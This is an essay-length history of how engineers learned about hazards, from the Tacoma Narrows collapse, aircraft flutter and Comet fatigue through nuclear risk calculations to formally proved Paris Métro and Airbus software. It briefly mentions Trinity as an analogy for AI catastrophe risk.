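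On 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was rising and falling 38 times a minute. It suddenly began to twist instead, at 12 cycles a minute, tilting the roadway 45 degrees each way (Griggs 2022). Most of the main span fell soon after eleven o'clock. No one died. A federal board of three engineers concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces designers usually considered, including wind, and that oscillation had destroyed it.

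A simple equation for the deck's angle of twist, *θ*, shows why static strength was not enough:

*I* *θ*′′ + (*c* − *aU*) *θ*′ + *kθ* = 0

The primes now mean differentiation with respect to time. *I* is the deck's rotational inertia, *k* its stiffness against twisting, and *c* the damping that removes energy from the motion. *U* is the wind speed, and *a* measures how strongly the wind pushes the deck in the direction it is already turning. A static calculation involves only *k*. But once *U* exceeds *c*/*a*, the middle term changes sign and each swing is larger than the last, even in a steady wind. On a real bridge *a* depends on the shape of the deck and the speed of the twisting, so engineers measure the effect in a wind tunnel.

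Irvine (2009) calls this negative damping and considers it the leading explanation. Ordinary resonance would have required gusts that matched the bridge's natural frequency, but the turbulence was random. Engineers still dispute the details. In March 1941 the federal board found no convincing evidence that aerodynamic instability had caused the vertical motion, though it accepted that twisting tended to grow in stronger winds. Two months later the Franklin Institute's journal published a note titled *Model tests showed aerodynamic instability of tacoma narrows bridge* (1941).

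Wind had already wrecked several light, flexible suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, the last major one in 1889, and John Roebling had designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable against it. According to WSDOT, designers in the 1930s blamed those early failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. After the Tacoma bridge collapsed, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed the old cases and wrote that its movements "were not new" and that engineers had forgotten the earlier ones.

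Deflection theory had given designers a sound reason to remove stiffness that their predecessors had added from experience, but that stiffness had also protected bridges from a hazard the theory did not account for.

The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep and open gratings that let wind through the deck. Engineers still use deflection theory, but they now add an aerodynamic analysis. WSDOT reports that the US government requires wind-tunnel tests on a model of every bridge built with federal funds.

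### Aircraft flutter

Aircraft designers already had a theory of self-feeding oscillation, which they call *flutter*, when the bridge fell. Flutter can tear off a wing or tail within seconds. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) dates the first recorded case to 1916, when the fuselage of a Handley Page bomber twisted while its two elevators swung in opposite directions. Engineers fixed the problem by joining the elevators with a tube.

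Flutter usually involves two or more motions that reinforce each other. An aileron is the hinged surface that rolls the aircraft. If its weight lies behind its hinge, it lags when the wing moves, and the resulting change in lift can drive the wing further. A. G. von Baumhauer and C. Koning suggested adding weight near the hinge line to balance the aileron. Frazer (1929), in *Aeroplane Wing Flutter*, believed that they had begun the theory of wing oscillations with a 1923 paper. Pilots had been encountering flutter for years by then.

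In 1935 Theodore Theodorsen, who worked for the American government's aeronautics committee, published a general solution to the flutter problem in *General Theory of Aerodynamic Instability and the Mechanism of Flutter*. He calculated the air forces on a wing that bends, twists and has a moving aileron, assuming that the air has no friction and leaves the trailing edge smoothly. An oscillating wing sheds small vortices, which alter its lift a moment later. The effect depends on *k* = *ωb*/*U*, where *ω* is the frequency, *b* is half the wing's width from front to back, and *U* is the airspeed. As *k* rises from zero, the main part of the lift falls from its steady-flow value towards half that value, and its timing shifts.

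To find the speed at which flutter begins, Theodorsen assumed that the wing oscillates steadily, neither growing nor dying away in its motion. The three motions give three equations, which have such a solution only if a certain determinant is zero. The determinant is a complex number, so its real and imaginary parts must both be zero, and these two conditions determine the two unknowns, airspeed and frequency. A designer can therefore estimate a wing's flutter speed before building it. The arithmetic was laborious by hand. Perry (2019), in *Theodorsen's and Garrick's Computational Aeroelasticity, Revisited*, recomputed the numerical results of this report and the two that followed, and found errors among them.

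Testing changed at about the same time. Until then, pilots had tested a new aircraft by flying it to its maximum speed to see whether it held together. In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe used a rotating weight to shake an aircraft's structure in flight at gradually increasing airspeeds. He plotted the size of the vibrations, which should rise steeply as flutter approaches. The method worked on several aircraft until a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during tests in 1938, probably because the equipment for shaking it and recording the vibrations was inadequate.

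Designers now calculate the flutter speed, usually check it with wind-tunnel models and ground vibration tests, and then test the aircraft in flight. Kehoe still considers flight testing hazardous because damping measured at safe speeds does not reliably predict damping at higher speeds, and a stable aircraft can become unstable when it flies only a few knots faster. In 1986 a Transavia PL12 passed its flutter test but later oscillated violently in rough weather, which shook it harder than the test had.

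New kinds of aircraft also took engineers outside the conditions the early theory covered. Between 1947 and 1956 there were 21 cases of control surfaces "buzzing" near the speed of sound, and seven cases involving external loads or engines mounted on pylons. An editorial in Aircraft Engineering (1951) complained that designers of high-speed aircraft could only tackle each problem as it arose, and lamented the loss of expert test pilots. Plane & Pilot's *Fixing Flutter Is Nothing New* warns that government certification still does not rule out flutter. But the calculations and tests often let engineers find the problem while only a test crew is at risk.

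### The de Havilland Comet

An airliner's cabin is a pressure vessel, like a boiler. In May 1952 the Comet became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners. The pressure inside its cabin exceeded the pressure outside by 8¼ pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual.

De Havilland's engineers knew that they were going beyond past experience, and the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes their precautions. British rules required a cabin designed to withstand twice its working pressure. The company designed for 2½ times the working pressure and tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure. Its engineers and the regulator both believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail in service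 from *fatigue*, the growth of cracks under repeated loads that are each too small to break the metal.

Fatigue was known long before the Comet. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* traces the first article on it to 1837, but engineers lacked good ways to analyse and test a design for it. De Havilland calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the corners of the windows. Doubling the cabin pressure would raise this to 56,000, below the roughly 65,000 at which the alloy breaks. But 28,000 was an average over two or three inches of metal, and fatigue cracks start where stress is highest.

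In mid-1952, work on military transports drew the company's attention to cabin fatigue. The following year its engineers pressurised a front section of cabin about 18,000 times before it cracked at the corner of a window. They expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, and none had made more than about 800, so they took the result as proof of an ample safety margin.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights. The airline suspended its Comet services while a committee considered flutter, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue in the wing, loss of cabin pressure and engine fire. The committee thought fire most likely, and engineers modified the aircraft to cover what the regulator's chairman called "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet, which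 had made 900 pressurised flights, crashed near Naples.

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water. They pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of successive flights, and moved the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because a cabin filled with compressed air would have burst as violently as a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The cabin had already made 1,230 real flights, and it failed at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 1,830 more. Wreckage from Elba showed fatigue at the corner of another opening in the cabin. Using strain gauges on the test cabin, the investigators estimated the stress at the edge of the window at 43,000 pounds per square inch.

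That estimate seemed impossible at first, because it implied a stress of 86,000 at 2*P*, well above the breaking point, and the company's test sections had survived that pressure. The court's advisers explained that the most highly stressed metal had stretched permanently instead of breaking, so the stress there was lower when the pressure fell and rose again. The static test had therefore probably made the test section more resistant to fatigue, and de Havilland had used that same section for its 18,000 cycles.

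The investigators also expected the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress to vary by a factor of at least nine. If the company's specimen had been the strongest of its kind, the weakest could have failed after 2,000 flights, even before allowing for the strengthening effect of the earlier test.

The court did not blame de Havilland, which had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice. Engineers turned the explanation of this one failure into a test they could apply to other designs. A British rule of 1956 required a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. A. V. Roe & Co.'s *Experimental Determination of the Service Life of a Vulcan Pressure Cabin* (1957) described a fatigue test of a bomber's cabin and its associated structure.

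### From "fly-fix-fly" to system safety

After the crash off Elba, engineers fixed every fault they suspected and the Comet flew again, but they had missed the one that had caused the crash. O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety* explains that "fly-fix-fly" meant designing an aircraft with the best available knowledge, flying it until a problem appeared or it crashed, fixing the problem and flying again. This worked best with low, slow aircraft. Some people working on nuclear weapons and space travel decided that the consequences of an accident would be too severe, and that these systems had to be "first-time safe".

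According to NASA, each designer or manager on the Atlas and Titan ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s was responsible for the reliability of a particular component or subsystem. Nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system, and many problems at the interfaces went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of becoming operational. The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but it could not do so here because the missiles had no pilots.

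*System safety* analysts start with the accident to be prevented and work backwards through the combinations of faults, commands and human actions that could cause it, including combinations in which every component works. Designers then remove or control those causes. On the Minuteman missile, for example, analysts examined ways an inadvertent launch could occur. *Engineering Safety into Missile-Space Systems* (Gordon, 1964) described the approach as a new methodology that developers were contractually required to follow from the design stage onwards.

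The method still depends on people thinking of the right causes. The committee that met after the Elba crash made such a list of possible causes, including fatigue and loss of cabin pressure. But its members looked for fatigue mainly in the wing and had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin. System safety also came partly from trial and error, since the missile explosions helped persuade the Air Force to adopt it.

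### Theory before and after the failures

| Hazard | How engineers found it | Theory before | Theory after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosions | Repeated explosions, then experiments | Simple stress formula, with little knowledge of conditions in service | Standards for construction and inspection |
| Wind-driven twisting of bridges | Collapse in 1940, after forgotten nineteenth-century failures | Deflection theory, which covered static loads | Aerodynamic analysis and wind-tunnel tests before construction |
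| Aircraft flutter | Incidents from 1916 onwards | None at first | Calculation of flutter speed, then ground and flight tests |
| Cabin fatigue | Two crashes in 1954, then a tank test | Static strength calculations and a misleading fatigue test | Repeated-loading tests on a complete, unused cabin |

In all four cases, people met the hazard before they had an adequate theory of it. At Tacoma and de Havilland, the existing theory also encouraged confidence in a dangerous design. Othmar Ammann, a bridge designer who sat on the federal board, concluded that neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide to the problems raised by structures on a new scale, and that engineers must accept the resulting failures as "a price for human progress". The sociologist John Downer similarly attributes the reliability of airliners largely to long service experience with designs that change slowly.

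The history of London's Millennium Bridge supports Ammann's view. Its designers had sixty years of aerodynamic theory, but when the bridge opened in 2000, the crowd made it sway sideways. People adjusted their steps to the movement, which increased it, and the operators closed the bridge within 72 hours. The chief engineer said a worldwide search had turned up only one possible precedent, a footbridge in Japan.

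But a theory, unlike a repair, applies to designs that nobody has built yet. An engineer who knew only that the Handley Page bomber needed a tube between its elevators could infer little about the next aircraft's wings. Theodorsen's equations covered wings with and without ailerons, for any combination of mass and stiffness. After 1940, designers of long suspension bridges could find aerodynamic instability in a model instead of losing another bridge of each new shape. This large benefit does not depend on the theory having come before the first failures.

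Theory therefore protects a new design less well the further the design departs from the conditions in which engineers have checked the theory. Moisseiff's bridge was too light and slender for a static theory, and aircraft near the speed of sound were too fast for the early flutter equations. Software has since caused aircraft accidents that no theory of metal or airflow covers.

Engineers can also arrange to make their first mistakes where they do little harm. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* describes how the Wright brothers built their own wind tunnel after finding that published aerodynamic tables were wrong. They learned to fly by trial and error, but they flew gliders like kites, stayed low and practised over soft sand so that they were likely to survive their mistakes. Even so, Orville Wright later crashed during a demonstration, killing his passenger.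 The approach also works only if a small trial reveals the same hazard as full-scale use, and de Havilland's test section did not.

### Histories built from disasters

Historians chose these four cases for their failures, so the cases share the record's bias towards disasters. Senior engineers who studied Eldridge's 25-foot truss believe it would have survived the wind that destroyed Moisseiff's deck. If the state had built Eldridge's design, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would probably not appear in any discussion of the limits of theory.

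The same problem affects individual projects. De Havilland's engineers considered the failure of windows, doors and hatches a serious risk and tested window panes to very high pressures. The panes did not cause the Elba crash. The tests may have prevented other accidents, but the inquiry had no reason to count those accidents.

Only the boiler study's figures per person-mile correct the impression, given by a bare list of explosions, that the technology was out of control until Congress acted. Nobody can work out a similar rate for design calculations, because nobody counted the dangerous bridges and aircraft that engineers rejected on paper.

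## Nuclear technology: calculations made before the first trial

After a bridge fell or an aircraft crashed, engineers could study the wreckage and improve the next design. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had to consider an accident that would have killed everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. They and their successors also designed reactors and bombs unlike any that existed, so they had to rely on calculation more than boiler makers ever did.

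### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released might heat more air, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, an expert on how hot gases cool by radiation.

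Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report, LA-602, in 1946. That was a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. It isn't clear how closely the report follows the calculations that physicists relied on before the test.

The three compared two rates. For the reaction to spread, fusion must supply energy to the hot air faster than the air loses it. The most energetic reaction they considered turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second is

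*G* = ½ *n σ v Q*

where *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit of volume, *v* their average relative speed and *Q* the energy of one reaction. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. The cross-section, *σ*, is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another.

Nobody had measured *σ* for this reaction, so the three used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, as if every sufficiently energetic collision caused fusion. They also assumed every reaction released the maximum energy. At a temperature of 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), the formula gives a gain of about 1.3 MeV per nucleus every microsecond.

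Hot nuclei lose energy to electrons, which emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Teller and his colleagues called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". At lower temperatures it is in the thousands, but just above 10 MeV it falls to about 1.6. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher quotes them as calling this fall "disquieting".

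A factor of 1.6 would be uncomfortably small if a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a forum post replying to an AI researcher who had used the episode as an analogy, explains why it could not. The alpha particles travel about 57 metres through air, so they would carry their energy out of any much smaller hot region. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the energy from splitting more than a million kilograms of plutonium, even if all that energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb split about one kilogram, and perhaps 1% of its energy was available to heat the air this way. By the post's estimate, the bomb fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

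The argument needs only an upper limit on the gain and a lower limit on the loss, so the physicists could replace each unknown quantity with a pessimistic guess. But they could do this only for the processes they had thought of. They conceded a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They asked for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

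Accounts differ on how much doubt remained on the day of the test. Wiescher and Langanke say that without measured cross-sections, physicists could not rule out ignition. According to the forum post, they had already found the probability to be zero with reasonable certainty. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations. The missing measurements probably mattered less than this suggests. A cross-section several times larger would have removed the margin of 1.6 but would not have supplied the energy needed to heat the air.

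Larger bombs and underwater tests revived the worry, since water is denser than air and contains more hydrogen. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the cross-sections, without telling the experimenters directly why anyone wanted the measurements. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than Teller's group had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has.

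### Castle Bravo

Physicists needed only a limit to rule out ignition of the atmosphere, but they needed a reasonably accurate prediction of a hydrogen bomb's yield to test it near inhabited islands. Their prediction for a 1954 test was badly wrong.

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a bomb of a new design at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15.

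Most histories blame lithium. Natural lithium has two stable isotopes. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. In the usual story, the designers left out a reaction by which fast neutrons also produce tritium from lithium-7:

⁷Li + n → ³H + ⁴He + n

The extra tritium would then have fed extra fusion.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. They agree that physicists knew little about the reaction. A paper published on the day of the test gave a cross-section of 50 millibarns (one millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres) for one way of making tritium from lithium-7. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 325 millibarns for total tritium production, close to the modern value. But when Bates and Chadwick's laboratory recalculated the explosion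 with modern codes, it found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. An independent check at Livermore gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, and they say the real cause may never be fully understood.

The article gives the conclusion of these calculations but not the details, so outsiders can't check it. Still, two laboratories agree on the conclusion, and the article contradicts a story that appears in Los Alamos's own internal documents. Investigators of the Comet crashes reproduced the failure in a tank, but after Bravo, weapon designers moved on quickly and left few records of how they had resolved the discrepancy. A plausible explanation was accepted for decades.

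Fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached inhabited islands within hours. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) describes emergency evacuations of Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik atolls and reports that about 665 island residents received excessive doses of radiation. It calls Bravo the only American nuclear test that promptly harmed civilians. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and also irradiated American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

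Besides the yield, the planners had to predict the winds and how much radioactive debris would fall where. Before the test, analysts had scaled up fallout data from Jangle, a surface explosion of about one kiloton, less than a ten-thousandth of Bravo's yield.

### Xenon at Hanford

An earlier omission did no harm because engineers had left a margin in the design. The chemical company DuPont built the first large nuclear reactor, the B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium for the Manhattan Project. In late September 1944 its operators raised the power to about 9 megawatts. Within hours the power began to fall, even though they kept withdrawing the neutron-absorbing control rods, and by the next evening the reactor had shut down. Some hours later it ran again, but the power fell in the same way.

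The cause was xenon-135. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into this xenon over several hours, and the xenon absorbs neutrons extremely well. It disappears either by decaying, with a half-life of about nine hours, or by absorbing a neutron. If *X* is the amount of xenon, then once the iodine has reached a steady level,

d*X*/d*t* = *yF* − *λX* − *σφX*

Here *F* is the rate of fission, *y* is the number of xenon nuclei per fission (about 0.06), *λ* is the decay rate, *σ* is the xenon's cross-section and *φ* measures the flow of neutrons. When the amount of xenon is steady, the left side is zero, and the xenon absorbs neutrons at the rate

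*σφX* = *yF* × *σφ* / (*λ* + *σφ*)

In a small reactor *φ* is low, so most of the xenon decays before it absorbs a neutron and the fraction on the right is small. Earlier reactors had therefore given little sign of the problem. In a large reactor the fraction approaches one but can't exceed it, so xenon never absorbs more than about six neutrons per hundred fissions in steady running. A reactor with enough spare fuel can tolerate that.

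The project's physicists had calculated that the Hanford reactor needed about 1,500 fuel channels. DuPont's engineers, who were used to leaving a margin in untried plants, insisted on 2,004. After the physicist John Wheeler and his colleagues identified the xenon that was absorbing the reactor's neutrons, the operators loaded the extra channels to compensate, and the reactor reached its full power of 250 megawatts early in 1945.

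The failure at Hanford was a loss of power that threatened the plutonium schedule. It was not an accident, and it neither hurt anyone nor threatened the surrounding population.

The extra channels protected the reactor against an effect that its designers had not included, much as stiff decks had protected older suspension bridges from wind. But a margin protects against error in only one direction. Spare fuel helps when a reactor produces too little power but would make matters worse if it produced too much. Bravo's designers erred in the dangerous direction by underestimating the bomb's yield. Xenon also remained a hazard after it was understood. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators withdrew most of the control rods to compensate for it, and this helped to leave the reactor in the unstable state that led to the explosion.

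### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

By the 1970s power companies were building reactors near cities. Nobody could test a reactor for long enough to measure the rate of rare accidents, for the same statistical reasons that apply to flight software. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. His team instead estimated how often a reactor core would melt by combining the failure rates of the plant's parts, a method called *probabilistic risk assessment*.

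An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and works forwards, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree's branches.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The core stays safe if the electricity supply holds and at least one of two emergency pumps runs. The supply fails one time in 10,000, and each pump fails one time in 100. In the fault tree, emergency pumping is lost only if both pumps fail, so if they fail independently the probability is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. Losing either the electricity or both pumps is enough to damage the core, so the analyst adds the two probabilities, which gives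 about two in 10,000. Multiplying this by the frequency of pipe breaks gives about one damaged core in five million years of operation. The analyst repeats the calculation for every initiating event anyone has thought of and adds up the results.

If one pump failure in ten has a cause, such as a flood, that disables both pumps, the probability of losing both rises to about eleven in 10,000, and core damage becomes about six times as likely. Knight and Leveson found the same problem with separately written programs. It also occurred at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when a tsunami flooded backup generators. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, notes that the plant's safety assessments had relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and the independence of those generators.

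### The estimate and the accidents

WASH-1400 examined two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

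Downer cites two later calculations of the actual rate of serious meltdowns worldwide. M. V. Ramana calculated one in 3,000 reactor-years, and Taebi and colleagues calculated between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600. These rates are roughly 6 to 15 times the WASH-1400 figure. The estimates vary partly because people disagree about whether to count Fukushima, where three cores melted, as one accident or three.

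The estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years can be roughly checked against the operating record. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of core-melt accidents was about 0.7. Three occurred, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the estimated rate, three or more would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so if the estimate applied to all of those reactors, it was probably too low.

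Defenders of the study reply that it was never meant to apply to all reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design with dangers that American plants did not share, and no American plant has the tsunami risk of Japan's Pacific coast. American commercial plants of the kind in the study have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one in that time was about one in five, so the one melt does not refute it.

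It hardly confirms the figure either. By the 3/*t* rule for failure-free tests, confirming a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year would take 60,000 reactor-years without a core melting. Downer adds that if accidents in other designs are irrelevant to a plant's safety, as the defence claims, then so are the years those designs ran without accidents.

### Why airliners are different

Aviation seems to show that experts can predict very rare failures. American regulators require each critical system on an airliner to fail less than once in a billion flight hours, and officially they check this as nuclear analysts do, by testing parts and combining the results. Airlines have flown some designs long enough to test the predicted failure rates, which have usually been right.

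Downer argues that the tests and calculations can't explain this success. Engineers fire freshly killed birds into running engines, for example, and have argued for years over which birds to use, how many and how fast. No set of tests like these could justify a claim of one in a billion. In his view, regulators really rely on the record of earlier aircraft, because a new airliner differs so little from its predecessors that regulators can expect it to fail about as rarely. Manufacturers put fly-by-wire controls and composite materials into airliners only after air forces had used them for decades. Because designs change slowly, what investigators learn from one crash still applies to the next model.

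Reactors are too few and too varied for regulators to judge their reliability from operating experience. Only about 400 were operating in 2011. They belonged to several basic types and generations, and builders adapted even supposedly identical plants to local earthquake and flood risks. Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do.

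Downer's test case is Concorde, a supersonic airliner that broke with the standard design. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, and he concludes that it was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is too little evidence for that conclusion. By the same figures, if Concorde had been as safe as conventional airliners, it would still have had about a 10% chance of crashing at least once. Downer also counts the move to composites as cautious, although he acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers described it as radical. If nobody can say in advance how much change is too much, his theory is better at explaining past successes than at helping a regulator judge the next design.

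His central comparison doesn't depend on Concorde, though. Airliner predictions have been tested in a way that reactor predictions never have, so the success of the airliner predictions is poor evidence that risk assessment works for reactors.

Those who use risk assessment can defend it better by pointing to components than to aircraft. Whole reactors are few, but pumps, valves and relays are numerous, and analysts have long service records for many of them. Analysts can also use the method to find a plant's weakest points without trusting the final number. WASH-1400 had drawn attention to small leaks and operator error, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. It had also identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger. The NRC required American plants to prepare for such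 a loss in 1988, and the same danger destroyed the reactors at Fukushima in 2011. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using risk assessment more widely.

This reply is convincing about ranking hazards but much less so about the total risk. An analyst can learn from a fault tree that a shared power supply matters more than a spare valve, even if both probabilities are wrong by a factor of three. But a government deciding how far to evacuate people, or whether to build at all, needs the total risk, including accidents missing from every tree. Downer suggests that planners go back to studying what a severe accident would do, however improbable it seems, and reconsider putting several reactors on one site.

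### Learning from a few first trials

The survival of the atmosphere is weaker evidence for the ignition calculation than it appears. If the bomb had ignited the air, as Teller feared it might, nobody would have survived to study the test, so anyone who looks back at Trinity is bound to find that it did not. The physics is better evidence, including the cross-sections that experimenters measured afterwards.

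Physicists had run smaller reactors before the B Reactor at Hanford, and the United States had exploded a hydrogen device of a different design in 1952, before Bravo. These earlier trials did not expose the problems that mattered at Hanford and Bravo. The xenon equation explains why the smaller reactors did not reveal Hanford's problem, but nobody knows why the 1952 test did not reveal Bravo's.

Atmospheric ignition, xenon poisoning and Castle Bravo are famous because they make good stories, so we can't use them to estimate how often calculation gets a first trial right. People who expect advanced AI to allow no second try can cite Trinity as a case where physicists ruled out a catastrophe on paper. But those physicists knew which catastrophe to look for, could put limits on it with a few well-understood laws, and had three years to think about it after Teller raised the danger in 1942.

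## Software that was proved before it went into service

The physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere reasoned about a simplified description of air. Software engineers can reason more directly about the system itself, because a program has exact rules and a proof can apply to the same code that will later control a train. Engineers have used proofs on several systems that the public relies on, though what they proved varies widely.

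### Paris Metro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with no drivers. Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021) traces the choice of method for writing its software to trouble on another driverless line, in Lyon. Work there began in 1979, and the automatic pilot had budget and planning problems until 1992. For Line 14, its first fully automated line, the Paris transport operator RATP chose the *B method*, in which programmers prove software correct while they write it. RATP, the French railways and a research institute spent €3 million over five years turning a prototype of the B tools into something industry could use.

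Programmers using B begin with an abstract model that states what the software must do. They replace it, one step at a time, with models that are closer to code. Each replacement is a *refinement*, and programmers must prove that the new model does only what the old one allows. The tools generate the theorems to be proved, which are called *proof obligations*. The last model is concrete enough for a translator to turn it into code in a language such as Ada.

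An invented example shows an incorrect refinement and then a correct one. A train may leave a station only when all its doors are closed. The abstract model has one variable, *open*, the set of open doors. The model adds door *d* to the set when *d* signals that it has opened, and removes it when *d* signals that it has closed. The train may leave when the set is empty.

A programmer decides to store only a number, *n*, and writes down a rule that links it to the abstract model:

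*n* = |*open*|

In other words, *n* is the number of open doors. The program adds 1 when a door opens, subtracts 1 when a door closes, and lets the train leave when *n* is 0. The programmer must now prove that every operation preserves the linking rule. For a closing door, this means proving

*n* − 1 = |*open* − {*d*}|

This is true only if door *d* was open beforehand. Suppose doors 3 and 5 are open, and door 3 closes but sends its message twice. The count falls from 2 to 0, and the train may leave with door 5 open. The programmer can't prove the obligation because the design is dangerous.

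The programmer therefore stores one bit for each door, with the rule that *b*(*d*) = 1 exactly when *d* is in *open*. A closing door sets its own bit to 0, so a repeated message does no harm. All the obligations can now be proved.

The safety-critical software for line 14 was written in more than 110,000 lines of B, which the translator turned into 86,000 lines of Ada. The tools automatically proved most of the roughly 27,800 proof obligations. Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, reports that engineers on two B projects had to prove 3.3% and 8.1% of the obligations by hand, and left none unproved. The higher share, about 2,200 obligations, was line 14's. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, the other project produced 158,000 lines of Ada and needed only 4.6 person-months of proof by hand.

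The same source breaks down the effort for a B project, completed in about 2006, on New York's Canarsie line. Putting the requirements into mathematical form, which meant deciding exactly what the software should do, took 28 person-months, about half the total. Refining the requirements into code, proving obligations by hand and functional testing took nine person-months each.

CLEARSY, the company that maintains the B tools, says that nobody has found a bug in line 14's proved software since the proof was finished, either in testing or in service. Its *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims more than 25 years of reliability. The company has an interest in saying so. It also quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP, who said in 1998 that "the software was almost perfect the first time", which is a little weaker than no bugs at all. RATP relied on testing as well as proof. Boulanger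 and Gallardo describe how its own staff drew up lists of tests and ran them on the final software.

### Airbus flight-control software

A program can also fail by attempting an operation that has no defined result, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list or computing a number too large to store (an overflow). These failures are called *run-time errors*. An overflow led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. Astrée, a tool developed by French academic researchers, can prove that a C program has no run-time errors.

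Astrée cannot try every input, so it uses a method called *abstract interpretation*. It calculates a set of states that includes every state the program can reach and may include some it can't. If no state in this set causes an error, no run of the program can cause one.

Suppose an input *x* lies between 1 and 10, and the program divides by *x*² − *x* + 1. An analyser that tracks only the range of each quantity puts *x*² between 1 and 100. Subtracting *x* gives a range from −9 to 99, and adding 1 gives −8 to 100. This range includes zero, so the analyser raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because the true value is never below 1. It occurs because the analyser treats *x*² and *x* as if they could vary independently. An analyser that also tracks how *x*² depends on *x* raises no alarm.

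An analyser of this kind can therefore err only by raising false alarms. These are safer than missed errors, but they make a lot of work for engineers, who must examine each one and may overlook a real error among them. The Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas insist in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that false alarms must be reduced to zero. They explain in *Astrée* that this requires researchers to build the tool for one family of programs and users to tune it further for each program.

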